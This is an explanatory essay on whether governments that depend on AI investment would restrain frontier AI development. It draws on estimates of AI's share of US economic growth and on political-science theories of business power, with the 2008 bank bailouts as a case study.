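# Do governments that depend on AI investment restrain frontier AI development?

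## What governments gain from AI firms and what restraint would mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time, which can write software, draft documents and carry out long tasks in almost any field. A handful of companies build them, and almost all are based in the United States or China. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026), a paper by three Bank of Italy economists, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as the main American laboratories and Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Tencent and Z.AI as the main Chinese ones. The one notable exception it names is Mistral, in France. Google DeepMind has its head office in London, but an American company owns it.

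Most notable AI models come from the United States and China. Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea and one each from Britain, France and Canada. Companies made more than nine in ten of them. The gap in private investment is wider. The Next Web (2026) put private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. California alone received $218 billion. The comparison between the two countries excludes any spending by the Chinese state.

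A host government is the national or state government of a place where a frontier company is based. It gains growth, tax revenue and an advantage over rival states when the company does well. It is also the only body that can lawfully order the company to stop. Foreign governments can keep a model out of their own markets, but they have no authority over an office in San Francisco or a data centre in Texas. The US federal government also could not easily replace the companies with a programme of its own. According to Stanford HAI, federal AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024 totalled about $20.4 billion. That is 7% of what private investors put in during 2025 alone.

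### Four rungs of restraint

Restraint means a binding government measure that slows, stops or sets conditions on the building or release of frontier models. These measures vary greatly in strictness.

1. Disclosure. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws under which frontier developers must publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.
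2. Outside testing. From January 2028, large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year under the Illinois law, according to another firm's summary, Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor checks whether the company complies with the law, which is less than testing the model itself.
3. Limits on release. President Trump signed an executive order asking some companies to give the federal government 30 days to review frontier models before release, as reported in The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*.
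4. Limits on training or on the pace of development. A bill from the office of Senator Bernie Sanders, the U.S. Senate's *AI Data Center Moratorium*, would halt construction of new AI data centres, and so slow development by limiting the computing power available for it.

The third example is borderline because the order contains requests rather than requirements. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the framework officials reportedly finalised in August 2026 is voluntary in name only.

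The mildest restraints cost companies very little compared with their revenue. Penalties in Illinois run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, the same as in New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). OpenAI took in $10 billion between July and September 2026, and Anthropic about $17 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. At that pace, OpenAI brings in $1 million roughly every 13 minutes. Companies must also pay people to write the safety documents and auditors to check them, but these expenses are unlikely to be large enough to change any company's plans for a model.

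Delaying a release could cost a company much more than a fine. OpenAI's revenue over thirty days is about $3.3 billion. The company could keep selling its older models during a thirty-day delay, so it would lose only part of that, but a loss of even 1% would be $33 million, or 33 times the $1 million penalty for a first offence in Illinois. A halt to training or construction would affect the whole industry's plans. *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative* (Edwards, 2026) cites a forecast of about $646 billion in 2026 capital spending by the hyperscalers, the companies that own the largest data centres.

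A disclosure law leaves AI investment unchanged, so a government gives up almost nothing by passing one. Its willingness to do so is therefore weak evidence about whether it would adopt stricter measures. Only the strictest measures would reduce the investment that the government benefits from.

Governments can also restrict a model's release without stopping development. A company that may not sell a model can still train it, use it in-house and begin on the next one, although lost sales leave it less money for doing so. Official documents tend not to separate the two. The stated purpose of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, is federal oversight of both "development and deployment", but the words its acronym stands for include transparency, independent evaluation and reporting, which belong to the two lower rungs.

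### How $100 of data-centre spending becomes $33 of GDP

Money from AI reaches a host country's economy in four ways: capital spending, household wealth from shares, tax receipts and jobs. In the United States, capital spending rightly gets most of the attention. The economy grew at an annualised rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026 (the growth it would see over a year at that quarter's pace), up from the government's first estimate of 3.4%. Brown attributed the upgrade to stronger investment in AI and software and to consumer spending in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). In the first estimate, investment in computers and related equipment rose at a 37.4% rate, as Rainey reported in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (2026).

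Those investment figures overstate what the country gained. Gross domestic product (GDP) measures what a country produces, so statisticians add up spending and subtract imports. Hannah Rubinton, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, told ColoradoBiz that when an American shop pays $500 for a Chinese sofa and sells it for $1,000, mostly just the $500 difference counts toward GDP. The same subtraction applies to imported AI servers. Nvidia designs the leading chips in the United States, but factories in Taiwan make most of them, and the finished servers arrive largely from Mexico and Vietnam.

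An example shows the size of the effect. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that installing one modern rack of 72 AI chips costs about $4.5 million. Roughly two-thirds of that pays for the rack, and the rest pays for land, buildings, power supply and cooling. To keep the sum simple, this example scales the total down to $100 and assumes that the rack is entirely imported and everything else is American.

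| | Server rack | Building, power, cooling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as investment | +$67 | +$33 | +$100 |
| Subtracted as imports | −$67 | $0 | −$67 |
| Addition to GDP | $0 | +$33 | +$33 |

The assumption is crude and can understate or overstate the addition to GDP. Part of the $67 pays for American chip design, and if a third of the rack's price were American value that the statistics captured, the addition would be about $55. But some of the $33 buys foreign electrical equipment, and any spent on land adds nothing because nobody produced the land. The minus sign in the middle row removes a foreign product already counted in the first row, and does not mean that imports shrink the economy.

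The share of AI spending's contribution to growth that remains after imports varies a good deal from quarter to quarter. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026), by the Federal Reserve Board economists Soto, Thieu and Allen, adds up the growth contributions of software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then adjusts for trade in computers and parts. On its figures, as given in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP*, AI-related spending in the last quarter of 2025 contributed 0.75 percentage points to growth before imports and 0.14 after, or about a fifth of the gross contribution. In the next quarter, imports subtracted 0.45 points and left 0.73, more than three-fifths of the gross contribution. The difference depended mostly on when the hardware arrived.

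The building phase is also only the first part of the gain. At the prices Carpinelli and colleagues collected, the owner of a running rack can rent it out for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year, against perhaps $0.2 million in running costs. In the $100 example, that is $147 to $224 of sales a year. Those sales count directly towards GDP when the buyer is a consumer, a government or a foreign customer, but only indirectly when an American firm uses the computing power to make something else. Carpinelli and colleagues expect these sales to become about as large as the investment if data centres stay full and prices hold, though neither is certain. A limit on release could therefore deprive a host government of a good deal of future output, even though it would not directly affect construction.

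### The competing estimates

Published estimates of AI's share of US growth range from nearly all of it to about an eighth. Fortune (2025) reported that Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, calculated that without information-processing equipment and software the economy would have grown at an annual rate of just 0.1% in the first half of 2025. His calculation does not deduct imports. Oliver Allen of the consultancy Pantheon Macroeconomics told Edwards that AI-related sectors supplied 0.3 percentage points of the 2.5% average growth in the first three quarters of 2025.

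Carpinelli and colleagues give one of the lower estimates for the same nine months. Before subtracting imports, technology investment added more than a point to growth in the first quarter. After subtracting them, it added almost 0.3 points, then 0.6 and 0.2 in the next two quarters. They describe this as around 20% of growth, though the rounded figures give closer to 15%. Consumers contributed 0.4, 1.7 and 2.4 points over the same quarters, which undercuts the claim that AI was driving the whole economy. The paper also cautions that its estimate may understate technology's role, because technology accounted for about 40% of growth in the first half of the year when output was measured by industry instead of by spending. Economists at the St. Louis Fed also produced a higher estimate. Rubinton and Patro's *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (2026) examined the investment boom, and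 the bank's figure for the nine months was 0.97 points. CFO Dive compared this with 0.81 points for technology investment in 2000, during the internet construction boom.

The most widely used estimate for 2026 comes from the Dutch bank ING, which attributes "around a third" of US economic growth to AI. In *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, ING's Knightley examined growth over the year to the second quarter of 2026. He began with all information-processing equipment, software and data-centre construction, which made up 50% of growth. Because that category includes photocopiers and medical instruments, he narrowed it to computers, peripherals and software, which made up 44%. He then subtracted net imports of computers and semiconductors, adjusted for their rising prices, which left 36%. Finally, he lowered the estimate to around a third because some of the software and computers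 are unrelated to AI.

That last step is a judgement, as he acknowledges. The Federal Reserve Board figures give a similar share for the first quarter of 2026, 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1% growth, or 35%. Both methods count all software investment and neither separates AI servers from office computers, so their agreement is weaker support than it appears. A third is still a reasonable working estimate for 2026, though it is more likely too high than too low.

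In *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, Juniewicz estimated that spending on AI infrastructure equalled about 0.8% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026. To isolate AI, Epoch AI projected the 2015–2022 trend in computer investment forward and attributed all investment above that trend to the boom. It then added official data on data-centre construction and its own estimate of spending on networking equipment. The figure excludes software and includes spending on imported hardware.

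These numbers don't measure how much growth the country would lose if the spending stopped. Knightley notes that other business investment fell, year on year, for six quarters in a row up to early 2026, and he suspects that AI spending displaced it. In The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable*, the economist Dean Baker points to firms that cannot find construction workers because data centres have hired them. If that is right, a slowdown in AI would free workers and capital for housing and factories, and the true loss would be smaller than a third. But the rest of the economy may have been weak for other reasons, such as high interest rates, in which case nothing is ready to replace AI spending. The smaller loss seems more plausible over a few years, but the larger one seems more plausible over the few quarters before an election, since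 builders and lenders take time to move.

### A share of growth and a share of GDP

A sector can make up under 1% of GDP and still account for a third of its growth. For example, if AI spending in a $100 economy rises from $1 to $2 in a year while everything else rises from $99 to $101, the economy grows by 3%. AI supplies a third of that growth but makes up less than 2% of the total. A category's contribution to growth is roughly its share of GDP multiplied by its own growth rate, so a sector that doubles in a year adds as much as one fifty times larger that grows by 2%. This rule is the core of the formula that Soto and colleagues use.

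Capital spending by the five big cloud companies rose from 1% of US GDP in early 2025 to about 2% a year later, according to The Overshoot, an economics newsletter. That rise appears to account for about 1 percentage point of the economy's 6% growth in dollar terms, before adjusting for imports.

Suppose AI spending in the example stays at $2 in the third year. AI is still close to 2% of GDP, but its contribution to growth is now zero. A government would therefore lose the third of growth that ING describes just by holding AI investment level. A limit on the pace of development might do that even if every existing data centre kept operating.

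AI's share of growth is also unstable because it depends on how the rest of the economy is doing, so a weak quarter can make AI look more important. In the last quarter of 2025, the economy grew only 0.2%, according to the latest figures in Brown's chart, so the 0.14 percentage points from AI made up about 70% of growth. In the next quarter, AI contributed five times as much, but its share was half as large because the rest of the economy grew faster.

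### Shares, taxes and jobs

The stock market is the second route. Household financial assets rose from $109 trillion to $142 trillion between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and mid-2026. Knightley assumes that people spend only about 1.5 cents of each extra dollar of wealth, because the richest fifth of households own most of the wealth and spend little of what they gain. That comes to about $144 billion a year in extra consumption, or 0.44% of GDP. His estimate generously attributes the whole rise in wealth to AI.

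This effect can also reverse quickly. Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* estimates that GDP growth would be about two-thirds of a percentage point lower if household wealth did not grow in 2026, after inflation. A 7% fall in share prices over the second half of the year would have been enough to keep wealth from growing. Officials know that investors can reprice a company the same day a government announces a limit on training, whereas a data-centre project takes years to wind down.

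Governments collect less tax on AI companies' profits than the companies' revenues suggest. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports third-quarter 2026 operating losses of $10.9 billion at OpenAI and $567 million at Anthropic, and companies without profits pay little profit tax. Governments get money from these two mainly by taxing their employees' pay and shareholders' gains as income, which matters most to California. Google and Microsoft are profitable and pay tax on their profits. The federal government also takes a share of revenue from some chip sales to China.

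Jobs are the weakest of the four. A car plant gives its government thousands of voters with a direct stake in its survival. A data centre employs many people during construction but few afterwards, and its product may replace workers elsewhere. Knightley reports a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas in which employers cited AI for 112,713 announced job cuts, 24% of the total. The firm warns that AI's effect on jobs will probably get harder to track, partly because blaming AI for layoffs can please investors. Knightley judges the overall effect on employment to be modest so far. Even so, a politician would have a weak case for defending the industry as an employer.

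### What an official facing re-election would notice

Politicians pay attention to economic growth because the government publishes it every quarter and it leads the economic news. Nobody campaigns on computing infrastructure's share of GDP. On October 29, 2026, five days before the midterm elections, the first growth estimate of 3.4% came out while Trump was on the way to a rally in South Carolina. "The country is doing unbelievably well," Trump told reporters, as Rainey recounts. When a routine revision raised the estimate to 4.3% in late November, Trump called the earlier number fake and demanded to know why voters had not seen the higher one in time, according to WSOC-TV's *Trump calls the pre-election GDP figures 'fake'*. He had no evidence for the accusation, but it shows that he thinks an extra nine-tenths of a point of growth wins votes.

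Voters gave little sign of agreeing. In the same report, 76% of those polled at the midterms called the economy "not so good" or "poor", and Trump's party lost both houses of Congress in the middle of an investment boom. Prices were rising at more than 3% a year and petrol cost over $4 a gallon, while the gains from AI went mostly to people who own shares. So the simplest account of dependence, in which officials shield AI investment because voters reward them for it, fits 2026 badly. Fear of a slump is a more plausible explanation. Voters who give no credit for a boom may still punish the government that ends one, and officials who expect this have reason to avoid the upper rungs of restraint. The midterms are not evidence either way, because the boom was still running when people voted.

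## How political science explains business power over government

A government that fears ending an investment boom may leave an industry alone even if nobody from the industry asks it to. Political scientists call this structural power, the influence that firms have because governments need their investment, jobs and taxes. Instrumental power is the influence that firms gain through deliberate political action, such as lobbying, donating to campaigns and supplying expertise. A cap on campaign donations would weaken a company's instrumental power, but it would not ease an official's worry that the company will build its next data centre elsewhere.

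### From the ruling class to business confidence

The modern debate began with a disagreement between two Marxists. In *The State in Capitalist Society* (1969), Ralph Miliband studied the people who ran Western governments, civil services, courts and armies. Most came from the same privileged backgrounds as business owners, and Miliband argued that they shared the owners' outlook. Writers in this "instrumentalist" tradition also point to more direct channels of influence. *State Theories* (Das 1996) lists several: capitalists hold seats in legislatures, advise governments, sit on regulatory boards, draft bills and fund parties.

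Nicos Poulantzas, a Greek-French sociologist, replied that the officials' backgrounds hardly mattered. He argued that the state's function is to hold capitalist society together, so it will protect owners' long-term interests whoever runs it. It may act against particular capitalists to do so, for example by granting labour rights to prevent unrest.

Both positions had an obvious weakness. Miliband's evidence showed that officials shared a background, but not that this background caused their decisions. Poulantzas's theory was almost impossible to refute, because even a law that hurt business could always count as preserving the capitalist system. Miliband called this "structural super-determinism" and complained that Poulantzas's book hardly mentioned any actual capitalist state. But the two agreed more than their quarrel suggests, since Miliband also thought that governments of every party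 had to keep investors confident.

Charles Lindblom, a Yale political scientist who was not a Marxist, gave a clearer account of how this works in *Politics and Markets* (1977). In a market economy, private firms decide what to build, where to build it and how many people to hire. A government can forbid a firm to do something, but it cannot order the firm to invest, so it has to offer inducements. Officials who want jobs and growth therefore listen to business leaders more closely than to anyone else. Lindblom called this the "privileged position" of business. Many American political scientists at the time treated business as one interest group among many, alongside unions and churches. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, Lindblom showed that these groups were not equals. Mobil, the oil company, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement denouncing the book.

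Lindblom's 1982 essay "The Market as Prison" added that governments are punished automatically when they act against business interests. If a government tightens a rule, each firm that expects lower profits invests a little less, and unemployment rises without firms conspiring. Officials know this, so they never propose many changes. *Politics is no Match for Business*, an essay on Lindblom's ideas, describes the same privilege in the dealings between Elon Musk and Brandenburg's social democratic government over Tesla's factory there.

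The prison metaphor is too broad to predict which reforms will pass. Market democracies have adopted minimum wages, pollution limits and taxes on profits, many against the wishes of business.

Fred Block, an American sociologist, argued in "The Ruling Class Does Not Rule" (1977) that officials need tax revenue and public support, which both depend on economic activity. That activity depends on "business confidence", the sum of individual capitalists' judgements about whether a country looks like a safe place to invest. Capitalists can make these judgements without agreeing on a plan or understanding what is good for capitalism. Officials therefore have more freedom when confidence matters less, as in wars, when the state directs much of the economy, and depressions, when investment has already collapsed. By this reasoning, an investment boom like that of 2026 is among the hardest times to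 impose restraint.

However, confidence is hard to measure before it collapses, so an official who claims to be protecting it may be sincere, mistaken or looking for an excuse.

### Przeworski and Wallerstein's model

These writers all assume a government that takes income from owners will get less investment. *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* (Przeworski and Wallerstein, 1988) examines this assumption with a formal model.

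Their argument involves three groups. Wage earners seek higher pay, which leaves less of the country's output as profit. Owners choose how much of their profit to consume now and how much to invest for later consumption. The government can use taxes and transfers to move income from owners to wage earners. They ask whether it can do this without deterring the investment that future wages depend on.

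The answer depends on what the government taxes and when. In an example much simpler than the original model, an owner has $100 of profit and can either spend it now or invest it for a year at a 10% return.

| Tax | Owner can enjoy now | Or next year, by investing | Reward for waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $110 | 10% |
| 50% on investment returns | $100 | $105 | 5% |
| 50% on owners' consumption, in both years | $50 | $55 | 10% |
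| 50% on owners' consumption, from next year | $100 | $55 | −45% |

If an investment returns 10%, a tax that takes half the return cuts the reward for investing to 5%. A permanent tax on owners' consumption takes far more money from them but leaves the reward at 10%, because it reduces today's spending and next year's spending in the same proportion. A tax on profits that exempts whatever the company reinvests works in a similar way. Przeworski and Wallerstein therefore conclude that the theory of structural dependence is false "in a static sense". Once the right taxes and transfers are in place, almost any division of consumption between owners and wage earners is compatible with continued private investment.

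The last row shows what happens when owners expect the tax. Suppose a party wins an election after promising to tax owners' consumption from next year. An owner can consume $100 today or $55 later, and so has a strong reason to spend instead of investing. Some owners might save more to protect their future standard of living, but Przeworski and Wallerstein find that investment falls overall between the time people come to expect the tax and the time it takes effect. So the state may depend on capital in a dynamic sense. A government could sustain the tax once it was in force, but the earlier fall in investment may lead it to abandon the plan or lose an election first. It could avoid the problem by acting without warning, which is difficult for a democracy that debates its laws in public.

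The static result is weaker where owners can move their money and themselves abroad, because they can then escape the tax altogether. It also concerns redistribution, not restraint. A government could probably tax AI companies heavily with little effect on data centre construction if it exempted reinvested profit. It could not limit training without reducing investment in training, because that is the purpose of the limit. Anticipation of a policy does not always reduce investment, however. A company that expects a ban on new data centres next year has a reason to start building this year, so announcing a limit well in advance might speed up construction.

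In *Politics and the Structural Dependence of the State in Democratic Capitalist Nations*, Swank (1992) looked for structural dependence in the tax policies of 16 rich democracies from 1965 to 1984. When business investment was low, governments tended to reduce the tax burden on companies, and they reduced it further during economic crises. In hard times, low investment was also associated with cuts in personal income tax. These effects were relatively small. Governments also differed in how they responded, and Swank concluded that they had choices.

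This is good evidence against the strongest version of the prison metaphor. But Swank measured how governments reacted to low investment, while Lindblom's mechanism works mainly through governments' fear of it. If a finance minister drops a tax rise to keep investment high, the data will show high investment and an unchanged tax, which looks like no effect. Governments can also easily adjust taxes by a point or two, whereas a decision to halt a training run is closer to all or nothing.

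### Why HSBC could refuse and Wells Fargo could not

The bank rescues of 2008 allow a closer look at structural power, partly because governments were not competing with rival states to build better banks. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on September 15, 2008, the American and British governments both wanted to use public money to buy shares in all of their major banks. If only the weak banks took the money, taxpayers would own stakes in the worst banks and investors would know which ones to avoid. But healthy banks did not need the money and did not want the government as a shareholder.

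On October 13, the US Treasury Secretary, Hank Paulson, summoned the heads of nine major banks to Washington. All nine banks accepted government capital, $125 billion in total. In London, HSBC refused to take part in a bailout, and the British government put $111 billion into two failing groups, Royal Bank of Scotland and the newly merged Lloyds and HBOS.

For *Structural power and bank bailouts*, Culpepper and Reinke (2014) interviewed officials and compared the banks' finances to find out why. Financial health alone does not explain it. By October 2008, HSBC had lost 14% of its stock market value since the start of 2007, JP Morgan 13% and Wells Fargo 7%, all far less than most other large banks. The important difference was where they earned their money. HSBC made more profit in Hong Kong than in Britain, while Wells Fargo operated almost entirely in the United States.

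When the head of Wells Fargo objected to the plan, Paulson pointed to the regulators in the room and warned that they would call the next day to tell the bank it had too little capital. The bank would then be unable to raise money privately, he said. HSBC had much less to fear from a hostile regulator at home. According to a British government adviser, it threatened to go to court and sent the head of its UK business, rather than its chairman or chief executive, to meetings with the finance minister.

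Culpepper and Reinke describe HSBC's advantage as an outside option, meaning what a firm still has if it turns the government down. Suppose two banks each make $10 billion in profit a year, and a regulator angered by a refusal can wipe out a fifth of a bank's domestic profit. A bank that makes 20% of its profit at home would lose $0.4 billion by refusing, and one that makes all of it at home would lose $2 billion. If joining the rescue costs each bank $1 billion, the international bank will refuse and the domestic bank will join.

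Lobbying doesn't explain the terms of the 2008 bank bailouts. American banks had far more contact with senior Treasury officials than British banks did, and Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson had run Goldman Sachs, one of the nine American banks in the bailout. If access and donations had decided the terms, the healthy American banks should have won better ones than HSBC, but they did not.

The episode also led Culpepper and Reinke to revise the theory. Earlier writers had treated structural power as something that works by itself, through officials' expectations. But British officials did not foresee HSBC's refusal and design the plan around it. They asked, and HSBC said no. Both kinds of power can therefore operate with or without a deliberate act:

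| | Without any action by the firm | Through deliberate action |
|---|---|---|
| Structural power | Officials soften a rule because they expect investment to fall | A firm rejects a deal because it can manage without the government's goodwill |
| Instrumental power | Officials come from the industry or hope to work in it | A firm lobbies or donates |

France and Germany fit the same pattern. Deutsche Bank, which earned most of its income abroad, publicly rejected state money and wrecked the German government's plan for a collective rescue. France's healthy bank, Crédit Mutuel, earned 94% of its income at home and had to join the French rescue.

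| Country | Share of income earned at home | Did all major banks take part? | Result for taxpayers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Wells Fargo 100%, JP Morgan 75% | Yes | Gain of $8–10 billion |
| France | Crédit Mutuel 94%, BNP Paribas 47% | Yes | Gain of $1 billion |
| Britain | HSBC 22% | No | Loss of $14 billion |
| Germany | Deutsche Bank 27% | No | Loss of $55 billion |

Barclays is one difficulty for this argument, because it also avoided state capital although it was weaker than HSBC and relied heavily on the British market. Culpepper and Reinke answer that Barclays could hold out only because HSBC had already broken the collective plan, which gave Barclays time to find investors in Qatar and Abu Dhabi. A British minister also told them that the government had no legal power to take a stake in an unwilling bank, which suggests that the law may have mattered as much as HSBC's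 foreign income. They reply that American banks could have sued too, but did not dare. That explains Wells Fargo's behaviour well, but it is less clear that British regulators had an equally good threat and held it back only because HSBC would have ignored it.

HSBC's refusal explains the form of the British rescue much better than its cost, most of which probably reflects how bad the rescued banks were. The last column shows that the British result was $22–24 billion worse than the American one. The US government's gains included money from warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at the crisis price, but the healthy American banks paid only about $3 billion for theirs.

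### The advantage of being disorganised

Woll (2016), in *Politics in the Interest of Capital*, found a different source of strength in the same crisis by comparing two pairs of similar economies, France with Germany and Denmark with Ireland. In France and Denmark, the banks negotiated as a group. French bankers and regulators talked daily and designed a joint lending scheme. Danish banks already had a common fund for failing members, and agreed to keep paying into it in return for a state guarantee.

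German banks belonged to three separate associations with little solidarity, and their attempt at a joint rescue collapsed. Irish banks approached the government one at a time or in pairs. Both governments paid for the rescues alone. By 2011, the rescue had cost Ireland about €35.7 billion, or 22.3% of its GDP, while Denmark had made a profit of 0.3% of GDP on its rescue.

Woll compares the negotiation to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. No government could let its banking system collapse. A government could press the banks to share the cost of a rescue if they were able to act together, but otherwise it had nobody to bargain with and had to give in first. Most theories of lobbying treat organisation as the basis of business power, but here it made it easier for governments to get the banks to contribute.

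Ireland is the most dramatic case but also the hardest to interpret, because Irish banks deceived their government about how much trouble they were in. Germany fits Woll's explanation, since its banks were divided, and fits Culpepper and Reinke's equally well, since its largest bank earned its money abroad. There are too few countries to tell which factor mattered more.

### Dependence runs both ways

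The rescues show that a firm's structural power depends on how much it needs the country as well as how much the government needs it. The usual measure considers only the government's need. Culpepper describes structural power as mutual dependence: HSBC was strong because Britain was a small part of its business, regardless of the bank's importance to the British economy. The side with the better alternative has the advantage. The government's alternative depends on what investment could replace the firm's and how soon, while the firm's depends on what revenue, staff and equipment it could keep after falling out with the government.

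This also changes how to judge a threat of exit, meaning a threat to move investment, staff or headquarters elsewhere. A bank can legally leave London or New York with ease, but it would give up the profits available there. Culpepper and Reinke note that financial firms routinely threatened to leave when the United States, the European Union and Switzerland adopted rules on executive pay, but that no exodus had followed by the time they wrote. Even a large company's threat to leave a country is weak if the company depends on that country for most of its sales. AI companies earn money in many countries but rely heavily on American data centres and investors, so judging them by foreign sales alone would overstate how free they are to leave the United States.

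The effect of dependence also changes as officials learn. After the crisis, British regulators wanted banks to fund themselves with more of their shareholders' money, called capital, so that shareholders would bear future losses. Banks warned that the rules would reduce lending. *Structural Power without the Structure* (Kalaitzake 2022) recounts a study of what followed by the political scientists Stephen Bell and Andrew Hindmoor. Bank of England staff concluded from their own analysis that better-capitalised banks would probably lend more. A new Financial Policy Committee had the authority to act on that view, and the press and public no longer trusted the banks. Britain tightened the rules, even though the banks were still very important to its economy.

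Bell and Hindmoor conclude that a threat to disinvest works only if officials value the investment and believe the threat. Kalaitzake thinks that this gives ideas too much credit. What officials believe is one matter and what investors then do is another, which leaves four possibilities:

| | Investors leave | Investors stay |
|---|---|---|
| **Officials believe the threat and make concessions** | Greece from late 2009: austerity failed to bring investors back | Germany, the Netherlands and the United States, 2009–10: governments cut spending although investors were lending cheaply |
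| **Officials doubt the threat and go ahead** | France after 1981: President Mitterrand nationalised firms and raised wages, and investment fell | Britain after the crisis: regulators tightened capital rules |

In Greece, what officials believed could have made little difference. In Germany and the Netherlands, either officials' beliefs accounted for nearly all of the outcome, or politicians who already wanted spending cuts used investors as a pretext. An official cannot be sure beforehand whether defying investors will turn out as it did in Britain or as it did in France. A government considering a limit on AI training would face the same uncertainty, and past examples from banking can reduce it only a little.

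Kalaitzake's deeper objection is that Culpepper, Reinke and Woll explain why governments chose different rescues, but not why every government in their studies rescued its banks or why the reforms that followed left the financial system largely as it was. Kalaitzake distinguishes between the choice of a policy from a list of realistic options and the limits that keep other options off the list. Structural power may operate mainly by setting those limits, where there is no vote or meeting to study. That is plausible, but it has the same difficulty as Poulantzas's argument. Researchers cannot tell from a policy's absence from the agenda alone whether officials fear investors, voters do not want the policy or it is a bad idea.

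### Why united business often loses

Business has structural power, but it also fights over particular laws, with mixed success. Culpepper's book *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) attributes part of this variation to how closely voters are watching. When an issue is technical and dull, politicians rely on companies for expertise and can give them what they want without losing support. Once the issue becomes "noisy", with regular news coverage and angry constituents, a politician who sides with business risks losing votes.

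The political scientist Mark Smith reached a compatible result by studying more than two thousand policy positions of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business association. According to Woll's summary, the Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. The issues that unite business are large ones, such as taxes and labour law, which voters also care about. A dispute over a narrow rule that matters to one industry attracts less attention and is easier for that industry to win.

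Other research that Woll reviews also finds little direct return on lobbying money. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed nearly a hundred randomly chosen issues in Washington and found almost no relationship between a side's resources and whether policy changed. Rich groups often faced opposition from other rich groups. Policy also tended strongly to stay as it was, which helps whoever likes the existing law. This especially helps an industry that faces few rules, because its lobbyists only have to block new ones.

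These studies probably understate business power, since they count only disputes that reached the political agenda. If fear of lost investment stops the most threatening proposals early, business can lose many of the remaining disputes and still get most of what it needs. Martin Gilens, another political scientist, compared public opinion on 1,779 policy questions with what the government had done four years later. The preferences of affluent citizens had almost twice the effect of those of business groups, while the preferences of average citizens had little or none. An industry may therefore benefit from the views of its shareholders without having to organise them.

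### When companies want the rules

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in 1971 that companies often seek regulation, whereas the theories so far assume that they prefer less of it. He claimed that an industry can use the state's power to keep out competitors, fix prices or obtain subsidies, and that regulators usually end up serving the industry they oversee. Economists call this regulatory capture. It works because the benefits go to a few firms, which have good reason to organise, while each consumer loses too little to notice. For example, requiring a licence to practise a trade limits competition from newcomers, though it may also protect customers from bad work.

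Fixed costs can have the same effect. A $2 million safety audit would barely affect a company with $10 billion in quarterly revenue, but it could force a start-up with $5 million in the bank to close. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) raises a related concern about rules that apply to AI models above a certain threshold. As the technology improves, a threshold that covers only the most advanced models today will later cover ordinary ones, including those of small firms that cannot afford to comply.

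Ball proposes that private bodies, licensed and supervised by the government, certify AI developers who volunteer, and that certified developers be protected from lawsuits over their users' misuse. Companies that can choose their overseer have an incentive to choose a lenient one. Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but these would depend on the same government supervision that capture theory gives reasons to distrust.

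Capture theory makes corporate support for a law hard to interpret. A company might support an AI safety law because it believes in the law, because the law would hurt its rivals more, or because it hopes to avoid something stricter. The theory is also easy to overuse, because if a company's opposition shows that a law threatens its profits and its support shows that it has captured the law, nothing could count against the theory. The law's requirements, and which companies they apply to, are better evidence of restraint than who supported it, since a rule that slows down a company restrains it even if the company supported the rule for selfish reasons.

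### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine describe an extreme form of this dependence in *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 series of essays. They start from the "resource curse", the theory that countries rich in oil or minerals tend to have worse governments. A state that taxes its people's work has a reason to keep them educated and healthy, because productive citizens pay more tax. A "rentier" state, which lives on oil income, can neglect its people and still pay its soldiers. Drago and Laine expect advanced AI to have the same effect, because if machines do almost all the work, governments will get their money from AI companies and the firms that use AI, and workers will lose their wages and bargaining power.

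*Position* (2026) proposes a tax on AI use and argues that governments should pass it before they lose the incentive to do so. The same reasoning would apply to restraining AI development. A state that already depended on AI revenue would have the least reason to limit the source of that revenue, and its citizens would have little power to make it do so.

No state is close to this yet. Drago and Laine suggest watching where tax revenue comes from. In 2022, company taxes of every kind supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country, while oil supplied roughly 75% in Saudi Arabia. OpenAI and Anthropic still lose money and matter to their host governments mainly through investment and share prices, which could collapse much faster than an oil field could run out.

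The forecast also requires AI to replace most workers, which many people doubt. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the rival view that AI will automate parts of most jobs, making workers more productive while those who lose their jobs retrain. If that is right, governments will still depend on taxes from people's work. Even if it is wrong, popular resistance to automation could force governments to act while voters still have power. In Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology and the economist Tyler Cowen both expect such resistance to be strong.

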